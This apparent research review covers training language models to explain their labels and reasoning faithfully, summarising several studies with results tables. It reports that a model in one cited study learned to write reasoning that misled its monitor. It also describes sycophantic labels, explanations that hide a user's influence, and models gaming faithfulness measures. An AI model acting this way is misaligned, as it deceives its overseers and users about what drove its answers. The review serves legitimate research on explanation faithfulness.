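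Automatic judges can create a similar problem. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning throughout training, and the model learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor. The study concerned misbehaviour in general rather than explanations of labels, but it helps explain why OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to look good.

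Preference tuning may also cause sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement highly. Ferreira and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2023) and Sharma and colleagues (2024), who link feedback training to sycophancy.

A model can change its label to agree with the user and still explain that label faithfully. Suppose a user writes "I hated this film" before asking for the sentiment of a review, and the model changes its label to negative. "Negative, because you said you hated it" would faithfully explain a wrong label, while "Negative. The plot drags" would hide the influence of the user's comment. Preference tuning could encourage both the wrong label and the false reason, since the label agrees with the user and the reason sounds more independent.

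The models in Chua and Evans's experiment whose explanations left out the influence of "Are you sure?" fit this description. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so the omission may have other causes. A base model might also follow the user's opinion, because in ordinary text, supporting reasons often follow a stated opinion.

If tuning taught models to hide reasons that people disapprove of, misleading explanations should be more common when sensitive features affect the label. Mayne and colleagues found no such pattern for race, sex or age in income predictions, but differences in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common. For education, the paper reports the increase in risk as about 40% in one place and 60% in another.

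The result is evidence against widespread concealment of social bias in that task, but it doesn't rule that out. The analysis measures how often explanations mislead, and race may seldom have changed the models' labels. If a model's explanations left out the influence of race in the few cases where it mattered, the average would barely change.

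## Can a model be trained to explain its labels more faithfully?

Ordinary dialogue tuning rewards explanations that read well. Training for faithfulness requires a score that depends on how the model behaves, and the tests described so far can provide one. Researchers usually have a model label a text and write several explanations. They then score each explanation with a faithfulness measure and train the model on the better ones. This usually raises the score on that measure, but the gain often doesn't carry over to other measures.

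Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring explanation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer that explanation over the lowest-scoring one. Neither method needs people to judge the explanations, but scoring them takes many extra runs, and the scores apply to the model as it was before training changed it.

### Training on the most influential word

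Researchers can also construct a better explanation themselves. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* does this for two Tulu-2 chat models, which are built on Llama 2 and have 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models classify the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), the relation between two sentences (SNLI) and the topic of news items (AGNews).

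For each text, the researchers replaced one word at a time with "REDACTED" and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell. This drop is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. They then turned the most influential word into an explanation in one of three styles. If that word is "hate" in "I hate waking up early", the highlight is "hate", the redaction is the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual edit is "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 itself supplied the new word for the counterfactual edit.

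The researchers trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of the original instruction examples to keep them from forgetting other skills. An explanation counts as faithful if making the change it describes flips the label in a new conversation. The table gives the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
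|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, highlight | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
| 7B, counterfactual edit | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, highlight | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| 13B, counterfactual edit | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

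Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 cases. The percentages look low partly because each explanation could use only one word. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, removing the most influential word flipped the 7B model's label 34.2% of the time. Removing a different word would rarely have done better, so 30.0% is probably close to the limit for one-word explanations.

Training on highlights reduced label accuracy more than the paper suggests. The paper reports no significant drop, but accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. On sentence pairs, it fell by 7.5 and 16.1 points. A less reliable classifier may change its label more easily when any word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations. Consistent with this, training the models on correct labels raised their accuracy to about 90% and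 often lowered their faithfulness scores.

The tweets provide the best evidence of a real improvement because the highlight-trained models also became more accurate on them, by 6.7 and 7.6 points. Removing random words from the same texts would show how much of the other gains came from unstable labels.

Training on highlights generalized best. When the prompt allowed any number of words, training raised the share of tweets whose highlights flipped the label from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Longer lists flip more labels whatever words they contain, but highlights also improved when compared at equal length. Redactions and edits didn't improve consistently in that comparison. The 13B model trained on highlights for tweets also improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics, while training on the other two styles transferred poorly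 to new tasks.

The improvement also carried over between styles of explanation. A 13B model trained only to name the most influential word in a tweet became better at blanking it out and at writing an edit that flipped the label. The words it chose varied with the task, often "not" and "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The researchers take this as a sign of a general ability rather than a fixed trick, but a person who knew nothing about the model might choose the same words.

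### Matching the explanation to the words behind the answer

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, by Sahar Admoni and colleagues, applies the recipe to free-text explanations written after an answer to a multiple-choice question. A feature attribution method scores how much each word of the question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation. If the answer depended on one word and the explanation on another, the two sets of scores will differ.

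The researchers compare the lists by Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. Suppose four words of the film review influence the label in the order "saves", "acting", "drags", "plot". If they influence the explanation in the order "acting", "saves", "drags", "plot", two words differ by one rank, and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the order is reversed, $\rho$ is −1.

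An earlier method used cosine similarity, which barely separated good explanations from bad ones. On ECQA's commonsense questions, the worst of five explanations by Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.077 on cosine similarity and the best averaged 0.087. On rank correlation, the worst averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. DPO training used the explanation with the highest rank correlation as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer.

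The table gives the average correlation before and after DPO for two attribution methods, with each model trained and tested using the same method. LIME blanks out words in 500 different combinations and fits a simple linear model to the effects. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one. The accuracy figures are for the models trained with LIME. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

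| Model and dataset | LIME | LIG | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 0.182 → 0.206 | 0.425 → 0.437 | 70.3% → 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 → 0.149 | 0.456 → 0.471 | 87.7% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA | 0.225 → 0.247 | 0.367 → 0.419 | 67.1% → 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 → 0.232 | 0.432 → 0.462 | 81.6% → 81.0% |

The gains are consistent but small. The paper reports them as percentages, which can make them look larger. For the weakest explanations on ARC-Easy, for example, it reports a 92.6% improvement, but the correlation only rose from −0.019 to 0.018, which is still about zero. Selecting explanations works better than training here. The untrained 8B model's best explanation out of five averaged 0.313 on ECQA, compared with the trained model's average of 0.206, although finding the best one with LIME takes about 3,000 altered inputs per question.

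SFT on the same preferred explanations worsened the 8B model's average on ECQA, from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs the contrast with a rejected explanation. Most words in a good free-text explanation have nothing to do with its faithfulness, and SFT trains the model to imitate them all, while DPO trains it to favour whatever distinguishes the good explanation from the bad one. This explains why SFT might not raise the average, but it doesn't explain the drop. SFT may have worked for Tulu-2 because the target was a single word, or a sentence with one word changed, so the model had little else to imitate.

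The researchers also had the tuned model explain answers that the original model had chosen. On ECQA, the 8B model kept most of its gain, with a correlation of 0.202, but the 3B model's correlation fell back to 0.227, almost the same as without training. DPO must have changed how the 3B model answered as well as how it explained. Its explanations agree slightly better with its own answers, but they are no better at explaining the original model's decisions.

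The gains carried over to two other question sets, CODAH and ARC-Challenge, but the 8B model lost 2.3 to 3.6 points of accuracy on them in three of four cases. Training had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, raising the worst score from 0.108 to 0.109 and lowering the median from 0.242 to 0.232. The plausibility ratings described earlier hardly changed for the Llama models.

### Rewarding a model for disclosing what mattered

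*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues) turns the word-insertion test into a reward for reinforcement learning. The model labels a text after a word has been inserted into it, then explains the label. It gets a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the label or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the label, so a model that mentioned every inserted word, or none, would earn the reward only half the time.

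They first used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the simpler task of answering yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their label. The correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. The models had become better at detecting the insertion's influence, but when they had to explain their labels, they often wrote that the word hadn't affected the decision.

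Reinforcement learning did teach the models to mention the inserted word. The phi-CCT, the correlation between mentioning a word and that word changing the label, reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. A second version inserted an opinion instead, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for this version, but it gives identical figures for the yes-or-no task, so one pair may be a copying mistake. The skill carried over to datasets the models had not trained on. It hardly carried over between random words and opinions, except that Llama reached 0.18 on opinions after training on words.

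The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which may leave readers with less context. They didn't copy more of the prompt. The researchers didn't measure label accuracy or plausibility after training. Before training, they recorded which insertions changed the label, but the trained model may react to different ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used labels from before or after training, so part of the gain might reflect how the model chose labels before training.

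In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps an observer predict its answers to other prompts. The explanation here is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In the main experiment, the prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and an observing model predicts what the answer would be without the cue. If the reasoning misleads the observer, the model rewrites it to say how the cue influenced the answer, and is trained on a rewrite that lets the observer predict correctly.

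One user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought it wasn't. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, and its reasoning repeated her opinion without giving it as a reason. After training, the model argued that eating the donut was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The label was still sycophantic, but the model now gave her opinion as the reason for it.

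On SNLI sentence pairs, the observer detected 87% of the answers that depended on a cue, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%. Training also helped with cues the model had not seen before. It helped much less with cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. Label accuracy typically fell by 1 to 2 points.

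The gain almost disappeared when the observer had to predict the model's answers to ordinary related questions. The observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative. Neither training on cues nor training on ordinary questions helped with the other.

### Predicting and reporting one's own behaviour

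Other researchers train models to answer questions about themselves that have known answers. This skill is related to explaining labels, but the models in these studies don't write reasons for a label.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicts what it would output for a given input. The correct answer is what the model actually outputs when run on that input. According to Hase and Potts, the model predicted its own output more accurately than another model could. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of this ability. It also warns that comparing two models may not prove self-knowledge, since training data may make one of them better at the task.

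*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) comes closer to explaining a decision. Fine-tuning first taught models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. For example, a model might learn to weight the size of a flat three times as heavily as its age, and it should then report that ratio when asked about its preferences. The models' reports were accurate, and further training on correct reports improved them. The improvement extended to decisions whose weights the fine-tuning had not set. Such a report could serve as an explanation, but for most labels nobody knows the right weights.

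In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question. The first, which is closest to explaining a label, asks whether the answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed, and to what. The researchers find the correct answer by running the model again without that part. The second kind asks what happens when researchers replace some of the model's internal activity. The third asks what kind of text activates a particular internal feature, and its reference answers come from an automatic labelling method that can be wrong.

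The researchers found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. On the feature questions, Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference, and Qwen3 8B's descriptions of those features scored 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier related model, scored 77.0 on the same features. The explaining model therefore seems to need only similar internal representations, and need not be the model that made the decision. Even when a model explained itself, a trained copy gave the explanation, while the model it described stayed fixed.

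### Better explanations, or better test scores?

A model could learn to score well on a measure without becoming more faithful, for example by copying the input into its explanation to pass the word-insertion test. One way to check for this is to train on one measure and test on another. Many of the gains described so far were found using the training measure or a similar one. When a Tulu-2 model trained on highlights is tested on counterfactual edits, the form of the explanation changes, but both tests still measure whether changing a word flips the label. Testing on new datasets and new cues helps check for memorisation, but the criterion for faithfulness stays the same.

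When Admoni and colleagues used LIME to score models trained with LIG, they found almost no gain. The 8B model's average on ECQA, for instance, stayed at 0.177 or rose to 0.181, depending on the training set. The researchers argue that the model didn't exploit noise in the method, because cosine similarity improved even though they had trained only on rank correlation. But both measures compare the same LIME or LIG numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence.

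LIME and LIG agreed on which explanations were best about as often as two random rankings would, although the paper describes their agreement as moderate. They chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. If the methods don't agree on which explanation is more faithful, there is no reason to expect a model trained with one to improve when measured by the other.

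Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, around this check. They trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one measure of faithfulness at a time and tested them on the others, using science and logic questions. Like Hase and Potts, they studied reasoning written before an answer. Four of the six measures edit the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. The fifth compares attributions for the reasoning and the answer, and the sixth tests whether the answer changes after the model is made to unlearn the content of a reasoning step.

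Training on one editing test improved another in 96 of 144 cases (67%) and improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. Training on the unlearning score improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. These rates are better than chance, so the measures seem to have something in common. But the gains were small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with SFT, when most of the measures run from −1 to 1.

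Some measures also conflict. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts to every edit would do well on the added-mistakes test and badly on the paraphrasing test, but a faithful model should pass both.

Accuracy on the science questions rose by 6 to 8 points on average and barely changed on the logic questions. The rise makes the editing tests harder to interpret, because they measure how far the answer's probability falls, and that probability can fall further when the model has become more confident in its answers. Some of the shared improvement may therefore come from better answers rather than more faithful reasoning.
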